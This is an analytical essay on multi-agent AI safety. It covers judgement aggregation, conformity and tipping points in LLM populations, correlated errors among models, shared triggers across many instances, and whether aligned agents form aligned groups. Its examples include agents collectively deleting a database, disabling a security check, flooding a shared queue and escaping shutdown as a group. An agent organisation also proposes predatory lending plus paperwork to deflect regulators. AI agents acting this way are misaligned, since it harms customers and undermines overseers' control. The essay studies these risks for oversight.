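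The problem also arises over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently say. If the majority opposes the cuts, the party has to overrule the majority or go back on something it has announced. A group of agents that keeps a shared file of past decisions is in the same position. Those decisions might commit the group to a new one that none of its current members would make.

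Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with avowed purposes will face the dilemma and must resolve it by imposing reason at the level of the group. He thinks groups that do this are intentional subjects and even persons of an institutional kind. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, dispute the use of voting theory to argue for group agents. Among other things, they argue that the axioms in List and Pettit's work can't naturally be read as descriptions. An overseer doesn't have to settle this dispute, since the software deletes the database whether or not the three agents make up a group agent.

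### Ways out, and what they cost

Groups do make consistent decisions in practice, and List and Pettit explain this by showing that they give up one of the demands.

A group can give up universal domain by getting its members to agree more before they vote. They need only agree enough that someone could line them up from left to right so that, on every proposition, all the supporters stand on one side and all the opponents on the other. If the number of members is odd, the one in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgements are as consistent as that member's. The three agents with the database can't be lined up this way, because each is the only dissenter on one of the conditions and all three would have to stand at an end of the line.

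Giving up anonymity means letting one member decide, either always or only when the votes conflict. This makes the group consistent, but only as reliable as that member on the questions that member decides. A human could have this role. In the calculation above, a person who stepped in only when the two rules disagreed would review one case in five.

A group that gives up systematicity treats some propositions as premises and derives its other judgements from them, as in the vote on conditions. The result can overrule a judgement that every member shares. This approach also requires agreement about which propositions are premises. One agent may reason from "it is safe" to "we can delete it", while another starts from the conviction that the deletion is wrong and concludes that it can't be safe.

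A cautious designer might find completeness the easiest demand to drop. If the group votes on *k* propositions and accepts one only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support it, its judgements will be consistent. With three conditions and a decision, *k* is four, so a proposition needs more than three quarters of the votes. In a group of three agents, all three must support it. No condition passes, but "don't delete" does, so the group refuses without agreeing on a reason. List and Pettit warn that a group which requires this much agreement would get very little done. That is a smaller problem if the group is only a safety check and waiting does no harm.

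The group could also accept contradictions, or refuse to accept what follows from its own judgements. List and Pettit reject both options, since it's hard to see how such judgements could guide anyone's actions.

### How agents settle on a word

Agreement before the vote seems the easiest of these solutions, but its value depends on why the agents agree. They may have exchanged evidence, or each may have adopted the view it saw most others take. Researchers have studied the second tendency, called conformity, using a simple exercise called the naming game.

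In the naming game, two agents drawn at random from a population each choose a name from a list, without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Then another random pair plays. People who play the game end up agreeing on a name, even though nobody asks them to.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with 24 agents and a list of ten letters. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The instructions described a game with one partner and gave the agent's score and its last five interactions, but did not mention a population. The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same model for every agent in a population. With each model, the agents came to use a single letter. This also happened in tests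 with populations of up to 200.

Some letters won more often than others, although each agent saw the list in a random order. This was true even for models whose agents showed no significant preference in their first choice. To find out why, the researchers looked at Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M. The agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. The first two figures don't differ significantly from half.

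Once the agents had a mixed history, they responded differently to the two letters. An agent that had played M and met Q, and had then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Agents that had played more rounds therefore chose M more often, their partners met M more often, and the preference grew. Testing one agent with an empty memory can't detect this bias, because it lies in how the model responds to a history.

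### Group size can create a bias or reverse one

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the same game to study how outcomes depend on the number of agents. They reduced the choice to two words and used eleven word pairs, many of them about social groups, such as "her" and "his". The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B.

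Running thousands of live agents would have been too expensive, so the researchers simulated them. They measured how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five interactions, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. In three cases the researchers also ran live agents, and the results closely matched the simulations.

With 24 agents, the individual bias and the group's bias differed in three patterns:

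- Interaction amplified a bias. Llama and GPT-4o agents began with a leaning between "American" and "Mexican", and their groups settled on the favoured word more often than that leaning would suggest.
- Interaction created a bias. Agents that began neutral between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- Interaction reversed a bias. Agents that began with a preference for "straight" over "gay" formed groups that more often settled on "gay".

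A group's choice was hard to guess from its individual agents. Agents had nearly identical leanings between "her" and "his" whichever of the four models they ran on, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and groups running the other two models settled on "his".

Larger populations made the outcome more certain. In a small group, a word that happens to do well in the first few interactions can spread to everyone. These chance effects average out in a large group, so the result depends on how the model responds to histories. Above some size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a developer who tested four agents would have missed it. However, large Llama populations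 choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more" often stayed divided.

For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replace the simulation with an equation. Let *x<sub>s</sub>* be the fraction of agents whose memory is in state *s*, and let *T<sub>s</sub>*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that an agent in state *a* moves to state *s* after it meets an agent in state *b*. The rate at which *x<sub>s</sub>* changes is then

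$$\sum_{a,b} T_s(a,b)\, x_a x_b \; - \; x_s$$

The sum counts agents arriving in state *s*, and the last term counts agents leaving it. In most cases, every agent's memory ends up full of the same word.

Flint and colleagues predicted the groups' behaviour from measurements of a single model, by giving it every history that a member might have. Asking an agent once with no history failed to predict it. These results therefore show that a small test of single agents can miss what a group will do, not that every such test must, as is sometimes claimed. Testing every history was possible because there were only two words and five interactions to remember, whereas nobody could list every history that a coding agent might have.

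### When a majority holds a group in place

In the naming game, agents earn points for matching. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed that incentive. They gave each of 50 agents one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". They then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked which of the two it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, including of their own earlier answers. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

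For one pair, "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the researchers made 25 runs from each of seven starting points. From an even split, agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently moved to gender self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents began with biological sex classification, some runs ended on each side. When 45 began with it, nearly every run stayed there.

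De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment. They define a group as misaligned when interactions among its agents lead it away from what it would have settled on from a balanced start. This definition does not involve human values. For example, the pairs include pizza and pasta, and a group that would normally settle on pizza but got stuck on pasta would count as misaligned.

A simple equation shows how such a group gets stuck. Let *m* be the balance of opinion, which is 1 when everyone supports A, −1 when everyone supports B and 0 when the group is evenly split. Let *J* be the pull of the others' opinions and *h* the agent's private leaning, with a negative *h* favouring B. Each agent chooses A with probability ½[1 + tanh(*Jm* + *h*)], where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. A large group then settles where

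$$m = \tanh(Jm + h)$$

Physicists call this a mean-field rule, because each agent responds only to the average of the others.

When *J* = 1.5 and *h* = −0.05, a lone agent chooses B about 52.5% of the time, because it has no majority to follow and *m* is 0. If 60 agents in a group of 100 start with A, *m* is 0.20. As the agents repeatedly choose again, all at the same time, *m* rises on average to 0.24, then 0.31, 0.39 and 0.49, and levels off at about 0.83. At that point 92 of the 100 agents support A, although each would slightly prefer B on its own. A group that starts evenly split ends with about 94 supporting B. The dividing line is at about 55 initial supporters of A, so the starting choices of a few agents can determine which option most of the group ends up supporting.

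A group can get trapped on the side its members don't prefer only if the pull of the majority, *J*, is strong enough. If *J* is below 1, the group ends up on the side its members prefer, wherever it starts. With *J* = 1.5, the group can't stay at A if each agent alone would choose B more than 60% of the time. With *J* = 3, that threshold rises to 93%, so even agents with quite a firm preference for B can keep each other at A.

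The study's own model is slightly different. It gives the probability of choosing A as

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m + h)] + 1\}$$

Here β multiplies both the leaning and the majority's pull, so *J* corresponds to β and the private leaning in the simpler rule corresponds to β times *h*. The researchers estimated *h* from answers that agents gave while looking at a list of other agents' opinions, so their baseline is an agent in a balanced group rather than a lone agent. The study is therefore good evidence that the starting majority matters, but weaker evidence for its headline claim that individually aligned agents become misaligned together.

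A group can get stuck on the side it doesn't favour when β is greater than 1 and the leaning is small enough:

$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{arctanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

The share of opinion pairs that met this condition was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. To test the formula, the researchers chose 20 pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that recovered. For the pair of renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma's leaning was so strong that its groups always recovered.

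In each of three model families, the larger model tended to follow the majority more than the smaller one did, though the difference was large in only one family. These comparisons are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect conformity to disappear as models improve.

### How many agents it takes to change a group's mind

A few agents that never change their answer might be able to move a group that its starting majority would otherwise hold in place. In the example with *J* = 1.5, suppose the 100 agents have settled on A and someone adds agents that always support B. Seven aren't enough, but eight move the whole group to B, and it stays there after they leave. Moving the group back to A would take 13 agents that always support A, because its members lean towards B.

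De Marzo and colleagues tested this with Gemma and the opinions about gender. They added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, and the group changed its opinion. It kept the new opinion after they removed the stubborn agents. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change. The researchers report that, for some opinion pairs, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones is enough.

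The stubborn agents' influence can persist in the group even when no member remembers it, because each agent sees the opinions it left behind. Finding and removing the stubborn agents therefore may not undo their influence. An overseer may also need to reset the other agents' opinions, or hide the majority opinion from them while they choose again.

Flint Ashery and colleagues found similar tipping points in the naming game. They started with populations that had already agreed on one of two letters, then added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to change the population's choice ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to a 67% majority for Llama 2. The Llama 3 populations had 48 members, so 2% was one agent. In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

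The threshold also depended on which letter the population was using. It took fewer committed agents to move a population towards the letter it would have favoured from the start. Llama 3.1 populations that began with the less favoured letter gave it up without any committed agents.

The range is so wide that no general figure, such as "a quarter of the group", would be a useful safety margin. Developers would need to measure the threshold for their own model and decision, and measure it again when they change the model. Counting agents may not be enough, because agents respond to the opinions they see. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a few agents that post much more than the others can have the effect of a larger group.

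### Do these games tell us about serious decisions?

The choice between Q and M has no right answer. An agent that earns points for matching its partner is sensible to copy what has worked before, and settling on M harms nobody. This conformity doesn't show that the same agent would copy its peers in deleting a database.

The opinion study comes closer, since its agents earned nothing by agreeing. But they received only the list of opinions, with no evidence or arguments. They couldn't usefully abstain either, because the researchers discarded any answer that didn't match one of the two options and left the agent's opinion unchanged. Where possible, the researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to a minimum. These conditions probably make the majority more influential than it would be in a real task, where an agent can read the logs or run a test.

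The wording of the instructions can also affect the results. In both naming-game studies, the researchers asked the model to act as an outside observer and say what "Player 1" should do. Flint and colleagues chose this wording partly to avoid triggering the model's safety training. That is reasonable for studying how conventions form, but it removes an influence that could make an agent resist its peers in practice. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of their instructions. The S-shaped response to the majority appeared in all of them, but the estimates of β and *h* changed somewhat, so a pair of opinions could trap a group under one wording and not under another.

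The mechanism seems most likely to carry over. Agents see what others have chosen, give those choices some weight, and then make choices that the next agent sees. Groups that share a forum or a list of approvals make choices visible in this way by design, but how much weight agents give them needs to be measured. The hidden-profile tests, in which discussion mostly failed to overturn misleading shared evidence, suggest that this weight can matter when there is a right answer. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which had real victims, raises the question of how much the agents that joined were influenced by those already taking part.

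Good evidence should weaken the trap, because it has the same effect as a stronger private leaning. If it is clear from the logs that nobody could undo the deletion, each agent may be so sure of its answer that no majority can keep the group at "delete". The risk is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous and each agent only slightly favours stopping.

Researchers could test this in the database example by giving an agent the same logs and permissions many times and changing only the number of colleagues who have supposedly approved the deletion. How often the agent refuses when it sees no approvals would be the baseline, and the change as approvals are added would show how strongly it follows the others. If ten approvals lower the chance of refusal from 60% to 20%, a group of such agents could delete the database even though most of them would have refused alone.

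## Groups of near-identical agents

Agents that run on the same model and read the same files tend to make the same mistakes even if they never exchange a message. Hiding the majority's opinion from each agent would therefore prevent conformity but would not make the agents independent.

Correlated failure occurs when many agents make the same error at once because they share a model, a context or an environment. It can happen without any interaction, whereas conformity requires agents to see what others chose before following them. An overseer can tell the two apart by running the agents in isolation, since any mistakes they still share can't come from copying.

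### Three reviewers and one fault

Suppose three agents review a change to a program, and each misses a certain kind of fault 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If they always respond identically, all three miss it in 10% of cases, because the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first one misses.

Real copies are somewhere in between. Suppose that half the time a single random draw decides for all three, and otherwise each reviewer has its own draw. The chance that all three miss the fault is then

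$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)^3 \approx 0.05$$

That is about fifty times the figure for independent reviewers. Ten reviewers would still miss it 5% of the time, because adding reviewers helps only when their errors are independent.

The shared draw stands for a blind spot. Copies of a language model can give different answers because the software usually picks each word partly at random. But if the model never learned to recognise a certain fault, every copy will probably miss it. A company that tested each reviewer separately would measure a 10% miss rate in all three scenarios. To tell the scenarios apart, it would have to count how often the reviewers miss the same fault.

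*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that a model's answers can be highly consistent even when they are wrong. Participants in a graduate computing course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI models, including on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions. With GPT-4.1, at least 40 of the 50 answers matched in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, gave less consistent answers but was right slightly more often.

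More consistent answers were more often correct for every model and test, but the relationship was weak. Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement came from the options' position in the list. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so newer models may have different error rates.

### What the jury theorem requires

The hope that more reviewers will make fewer mistakes has a mathematical basis in a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose *n* voters, an odd number, choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and their votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

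$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each voter is independently right 60% of the time, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. It is about 65% for three voters, 75% for eleven, and 98% for 101.

Copies of a good model can meet the requirement that *p* is above one half, but they fail the requirement of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be dependent even when no voter influences another, because they can have common causes, such as shared evidence or shared concepts. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's premise requires the defendant's guilt or innocence to be the latest common cause of all the votes. If all the jurors see the same evidence, that evidence is a later common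 cause, and when it is misleading it tends to mislead them all. For copies of a model, shared training is also a common cause.

A modified theorem requires votes to be independent only once the common causes are held fixed. But it also requires each voter to be right more than half the time whatever those causes are, including when the evidence misleads. Suppose the evidence is clear in 80% of cases, where each copy is right 90% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, where each is right only 20% of the time. One copy is right 76% of the time overall. Three copies that vote are right about 80% of the time, and a thousand do no better, because in the misleading cases their majority is almost always wrong, even though a single copy is sometimes right.

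### Whether a different model helps

Reviewers from different companies can still make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for correlated estimates in the discussion of group size, nine such judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

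The "correct" answers in this test were the majority views of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones on the questions where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Pairs of models from different companies were almost as closely correlated as pairs from the same company, at about 0.39 compared with 0.44. The most closely correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. There were only two same-company pairs, so this comparison is weak by itself, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found something similar among 349 models. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong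 answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random guessing. Sharing a company was associated with about 7 more percentage points of agreement, and sharing a basic architecture with about 8, so most of the overlap remains without them.

In that study, more accurate models also shared more errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, even though it compared each model only with models from other developers. If the trend continues, checks by other models will become less independent as the models improve.

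Two sets of results from October 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven leading general-purpose AI models that read both images and text all missed a second fracture on a hip X-ray, and a majority chose the same wrong option on 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases, though this is a small sample. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

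Some of this overlap could arise even between dissimilar models, because some wrong answers are tempting to any model. To allow for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how often each pair shared a wrong answer with how often other models did so on the same question. They treated two models as more different if their writing compressed poorly together, since text with shared patterns compresses well. Among 38 models, the most different pairs had 48% less excess shared failure than the most similar pairs, though still more than chance. There was almost no such contrast when pairs were compared by the meanings of their answers. A company choosing a second model might therefore do better to measure its behaviour than to rely on the brand. The study didn't test whether panels chosen this way make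 fewer mistakes.

These correlations can be applied to the code reviewers. If two reviewers each miss a fault with probability *q*, and their misses have correlation *r*, both miss it with probability

$$q^2 + r\,q(1-q)$$

With *q* = 0.1, two reviewers would both miss the fault 4.9% of the time under Kohli's same-company correlation, 4.5% under the cross-company correlation, and 1% if they were independent. If the correlations are similar for code review, which Kohli says they may not be, using reviewers from different companies closes only about a tenth of the gap between same-company and independent reviewers.

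A model reviewing a similar model's work may also approve errors because it would have made them itself. Goel and colleagues asked models to mark written answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This problem differs from reviewers approving work without checking it, because these judges did assess the answers. Running a program is a more independent check than asking another model to read it, unless the same model also writes the tests.

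### Harm from actions that are harmless alone

Agents with shared tendencies can make the same choices as well as miss the same things. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started work at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch (a separate line of work in the shared code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic lists this under "conformity", but it can happen without any agent copying another.

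In another experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their total reward. They could talk to each other, so the result doesn't show whether they acted alike because of a common cause or because they influenced each other.

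Such behaviour can do harm when agents share a queue. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. They quickly started background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

A group of agents can overload a shared queue even when no single agent is at fault. Suppose the queue can answer 100 requests a second and each agent sends 30. Three agents stay within the limit, but a fourth takes the total above it. With thirty agents, at least eight of every nine requests fail, and each agent then has a reason to send more. An overseer who read one agent's log would see only ordinary requests. A safe limit on each agent depends on how many others there are, so the queue has to enforce a limit on the total.

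Different models could flood a queue too, because each agent gains by asking more often. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with a mixed group, so it isn't clear how much of the failure came from the agents being alike. But if the agents are copies, it is less likely that some will hold back. Engineers often make programs wait a random time before retrying, which stops identical programs from all returning at the same moment. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on rules. It also expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments.

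The combined effect of many agents' decisions also matters in hiring, where being rejected by every employer is worse than being rejected by one. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of the applicants were rejected by all 20 employers, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them independently.

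### One trigger, many instances

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, applies this reasoning to misalignment. He argues that a catastrophe doesn't require a lasting goal, although many accounts of catastrophic risk involve an AI system that pursues a hidden goal in every situation. A model might behave well almost everywhere but badly in one context, for example by pursuing a reward so strongly that it ignores other limits. If many instances encounter that context at once, they may all misbehave at the same time.

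He describes two ways this could happen. Bad ideas or behaviour could spread from agent to agent. Or many agents, without any contact with each other, could meet the same trigger in a shared environment, such as an AI company's main code repository or a popular website. The trigger might be a planted phrase or just text that happens to have that effect on the model.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a one in a thousand chance each day of turning against the company, and has enough staff to deal with ten at once. If the triggers are independent, about one agent turns each day, and the chance that more than ten turn on the same day is about one in a hundred million. If all the agents share one trigger, nothing happens on most days, but about once in a thousand days all 1,000 turn. The average is one agent a day in both cases, so a company that tracked only the average would not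 see the difference.

Anderson concludes that a developer can't show a model is safe just by showing that it has no goal that persists across contexts. He also recommends monitoring agents with a different model from their own, ideally one from another family. The error studies suggest that changing the family may help less than he hopes, although they measured wrong answers rather than misaligned actions.

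Anderson mostly describes a possible risk rather than measuring it. He says correlated failures are less dangerous than agents plotting together, and that how widely copies would share a failure depends on its cause. His main real example is the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents there also influenced each other, so it isn't clear evidence that a trigger can work without contact between agents. He calls his reading of that case somewhat speculative.

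### What an overseer gains from sameness

The same similarity can help an overseer. Testing one copy provides information about all the others, and one correction can be applied to every copy. A group with five different models needs five sets of tests, and a correction that works for one model may not work for the rest. Similarity can also benefit other people. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg, who argue that applicants can do better on average when employers share an algorithm, because those who receive offers have more choice about where to work.

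Suppose a company has 200 agents maintaining its software, all running on the same model. They all read the same file of release instructions, and someone adds an instruction to put today's deadline above everything else. Within the hour, all 200 agents switch off a security check so that they can finish on time. None of them has a hidden goal, and none would have done this without the added instruction.

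An engineer who had thought to run one copy a hundred times with the new file beforehand would probably have seen the problem and known that it affected the whole group. Deleting one line corrects every agent, but the problem may take a long time to discover because all the agents behave the same way. If the company had used five models with 40 agents each, and only one model had reacted badly, 160 agents would have kept the check on and the discrepancy might have been obvious.

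Using five models also creates more ways for something to go wrong. Suppose each model has a 1% chance per month of encountering a trigger in the shared files. The table gives the monthly chance that at least 20 or at least 100 agents turn at once. In the last row, half the time, a single draw determines the outcome for all five models, as with the three reviewers.

| Group of 200 agents | At least 20 turn | At least 100 turn |
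|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 1% |
| Five models, independent triggers | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| Five models, half-shared triggers | about 3% | about 0.5% |

The company is safer with one model if 20 agents are enough to do serious damage, and with five models if it takes 100. But the last row shows that shared weaknesses remove much of the benefit of using five.

How much a single fix helps depends on whether the harm can still be reversed. If the agents have only given their branches confusing names, one new instruction solves the problem for all of them. But correcting all 200 agents at once doesn't recover customer data that attackers have already copied because the agents released software without a security check.

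## Whether a group of aligned agents is aligned

The composition claim is that aligned agents always form aligned groups. If this were true, developers would find groups much easier to control, because they could test one agent thoroughly and then run any number of copies in any arrangement.

Let *P* be a property that an agent can have, such as following its behaviour specification (the developer's published statement of how its model should behave). Let *S* be an interaction structure, meaning the rules for who sees what, who can message whom, and how the members' work becomes the group's output. For members *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>n</sub>*, the claim is

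$$P(a_1) \wedge \dots \wedge P(a_n) \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(S(a_1,\dots,a_n)\big)$$

In words, if every member has the property, so does the group that they form under that structure.

### Which properties carry over

Suppose two agents order medicines for a hospital ward. If neither ever orders a drug that the patient is allergic to, the pair never does either, because every order comes from one of them. Any ban on a kind of single action also holds for the group, as long as each agent follows it whatever the others tell it. This condition can fail, because an agent might refuse a person's request for such a drug but order it when another agent asks.

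Suppose the patient can safely take 4 grams of a painkiller a day. One agent orders 3 grams for pain, and the other orders 3 grams of the same drug for fever. Each order is within the limit, but the patient gets 6 grams. Both agents may be trying hard to protect the patient, but neither can see the other's order. The same two agents would keep the total within the limit if they recorded their orders one at a time on a shared chart and checked it before ordering.

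A group of agents can also fail to do something that each member would do alone. Suppose five agents see a dangerous test result, and any of them would phone the doctor if it were working alone. If each assumes that another has already phoned, none of them will phone.

Earlier examples have the same form. The hospital agents that replaced each other all obeyed the order to shut down, but the group did not. The three agents that voted separately on each condition deleted a database that all of them wanted to keep. Cases like these show that a group of aligned agents is not always aligned, but some structures might still preserve alignment.

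### Building a capable system from limited helpers

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose a structure in which a group of aligned agents is most likely to be aligned as a whole. They want to train AI systems for work that no person can do or judge alone, such as managing the security of a large computer network. In their method, iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of an AI agent, and combines the answers. The agent then trains on the combined answers until it can produce similar ones by itself. The person repeats the process with copies of the improved agent.

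The critical essay *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the cycle as

$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distil}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A_n)\big)$$

Here *H* is the person and *A<sub>n</sub>* is the agent after *n* rounds. "Amplify" means letting the person work with many copies of the agent, and "Distil" means training a faster agent to imitate the result.

At first the agent answers at random, so the person does all the work and the agent learns to answer only easy questions. The person can then use its answers to work on slightly harder ones. Christiano and his co-authors hope that the final agent will approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

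One of the test problems shows where the exponential growth could come from. The agent has to say where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied up to 64 times. If the agent can answer for one shuffle, its overseer can answer for two by asking where the item goes and then asking again from that position. Once the agent has learned to answer for two in one step, the overseer can answer for four in the same way. Each round doubles the number of shuffles, so six rounds reach 64.

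Several features of this structure might preserve alignment. The agent's goal is implicit in how the person divides questions and combines answers, rather than written down for the agent to maximise. Dividing questions and combining answers usually involves value judgements. Each copy also answers its question independently, so the copies can't pull each other towards a majority view.

Defenders of the proposal argue that misalignment has causes, such as training an agent to maximise a flawed score. If the first agents are free of such pressures, and combining them adds none, nothing should push the larger system towards bad goals. This argument can hold even if aligned parts don't always make an aligned whole. It requires that people can divide hard tasks into parts the agent can handle, and that each round of training reproduces the values in the combined answers as well as the skill.

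Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five small problems with exact answers, using a hand-written program in place of the person. The agents learned almost as quickly as agents trained directly on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a problem, while the directly trained agents needed tens of millions of solved problems.

These results show that the training can be stable and efficient. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can divide real tasks. The results also can't show whether values survive, because following a shuffle doesn't involve values.

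The final agent may not work the way the team did. The researchers expect it to find its own methods, including ways to solve a problem as a whole, because solving the parts separately is often inefficient. This is good for performance, but if the division of labour kept the team aligned, an overseer can't assume that an agent without it will stay aligned.

### How errors and omissions grow

Critics object that perhaps no agent in such a system understands what the system is doing. An agent can apply its values only to consequences it can see. If a thousand helpers each do a small calculation without knowing what the result is for, their good intentions cannot guide the outcome. They might even carry out a harmful search without realising it. For example, a group that generates many plans and keeps the one its members rate highest may end up with a plan that exploits flaws in their judgement.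 Defenders agree that this would make the scheme fail. The two sides disagree about whether difficult thinking can be divided up without causing this problem, which is a question for experiments.

Ordinary mistakes also add up. Suppose someone splits a question into ten parts, and helpers split each part into ten and then into ten again, giving 1,000 small questions. If each answer is right 99% of the time, independently, the chance that all 1,000 are right is about one in 23,000. If three helpers answer each small question and the majority answer is used, that chance rises to about 74%. But copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

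Voting doesn't restore instructions that were left out when a task was split. Suppose the original task includes a constraint, such as "don't reveal patients' names", and each split has a 10% chance of leaving it out of any given part. After three rounds of splitting, only about 73% of the small tasks still include it. Three copies given the same incomplete instruction will agree on an answer that ignores the constraint, however accurate they are. The person at the top may notice when combining the results, but only if the violation is still visible by then.

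An orchestrator with subagents has the same branching shape, except that an AI agent does the dividing and combining.

### AI organisations compared with single agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared groups like these with single agents on twelve tasks, ten for a simulated consultancy and two for a software team.

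In the consultancy, a client describes a business problem and the agents write a proposal. Managers, specialists and interns collaborate by email, and a communication director writes the final version. Each scenario is based on a US federal enforcement action, such as those over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests or a lender's discrimination against minority borrowers, so the most profitable plan is likely to harm someone.

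The software team has a project manager and several coders. One task is to write a program that recommends news articles to attract as many views as possible while limiting misinformation. The other is to write a sepsis-treatment program, like the one described earlier, that must balance cost against missed cases.

Each result received a business score and an ethics score. For the consultancy, seven language models from different providers graded each proposal from 1 to 7. Their ethics instructions came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's behaviour specification for its Claude models. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs and measured the results directly. They then converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

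The loan task shows the difference most clearly. A bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months and mentions that its most profitable customers are often lower-income households and certain minority communities, who extend their loans and pay late fees. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them and proposed loans that help people build a credit history. Its answer scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 out of 7 for ethics.

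An organisation running on the same model proposed finding customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. It also proposed keeping documents that would help defend the plan to regulators. The plan scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a shorter account of the work by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, reports that single agents averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while organisations averaged 0.8 and 0.35.

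Across the ten consultancy tasks with Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations of agents, on a 1–7 scale. Refusals explain part of this, because an agent that refuses gets close to full marks for ethics. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points. Single agents that did the work averaged 5.75, which puts the organisations at about 3.5.

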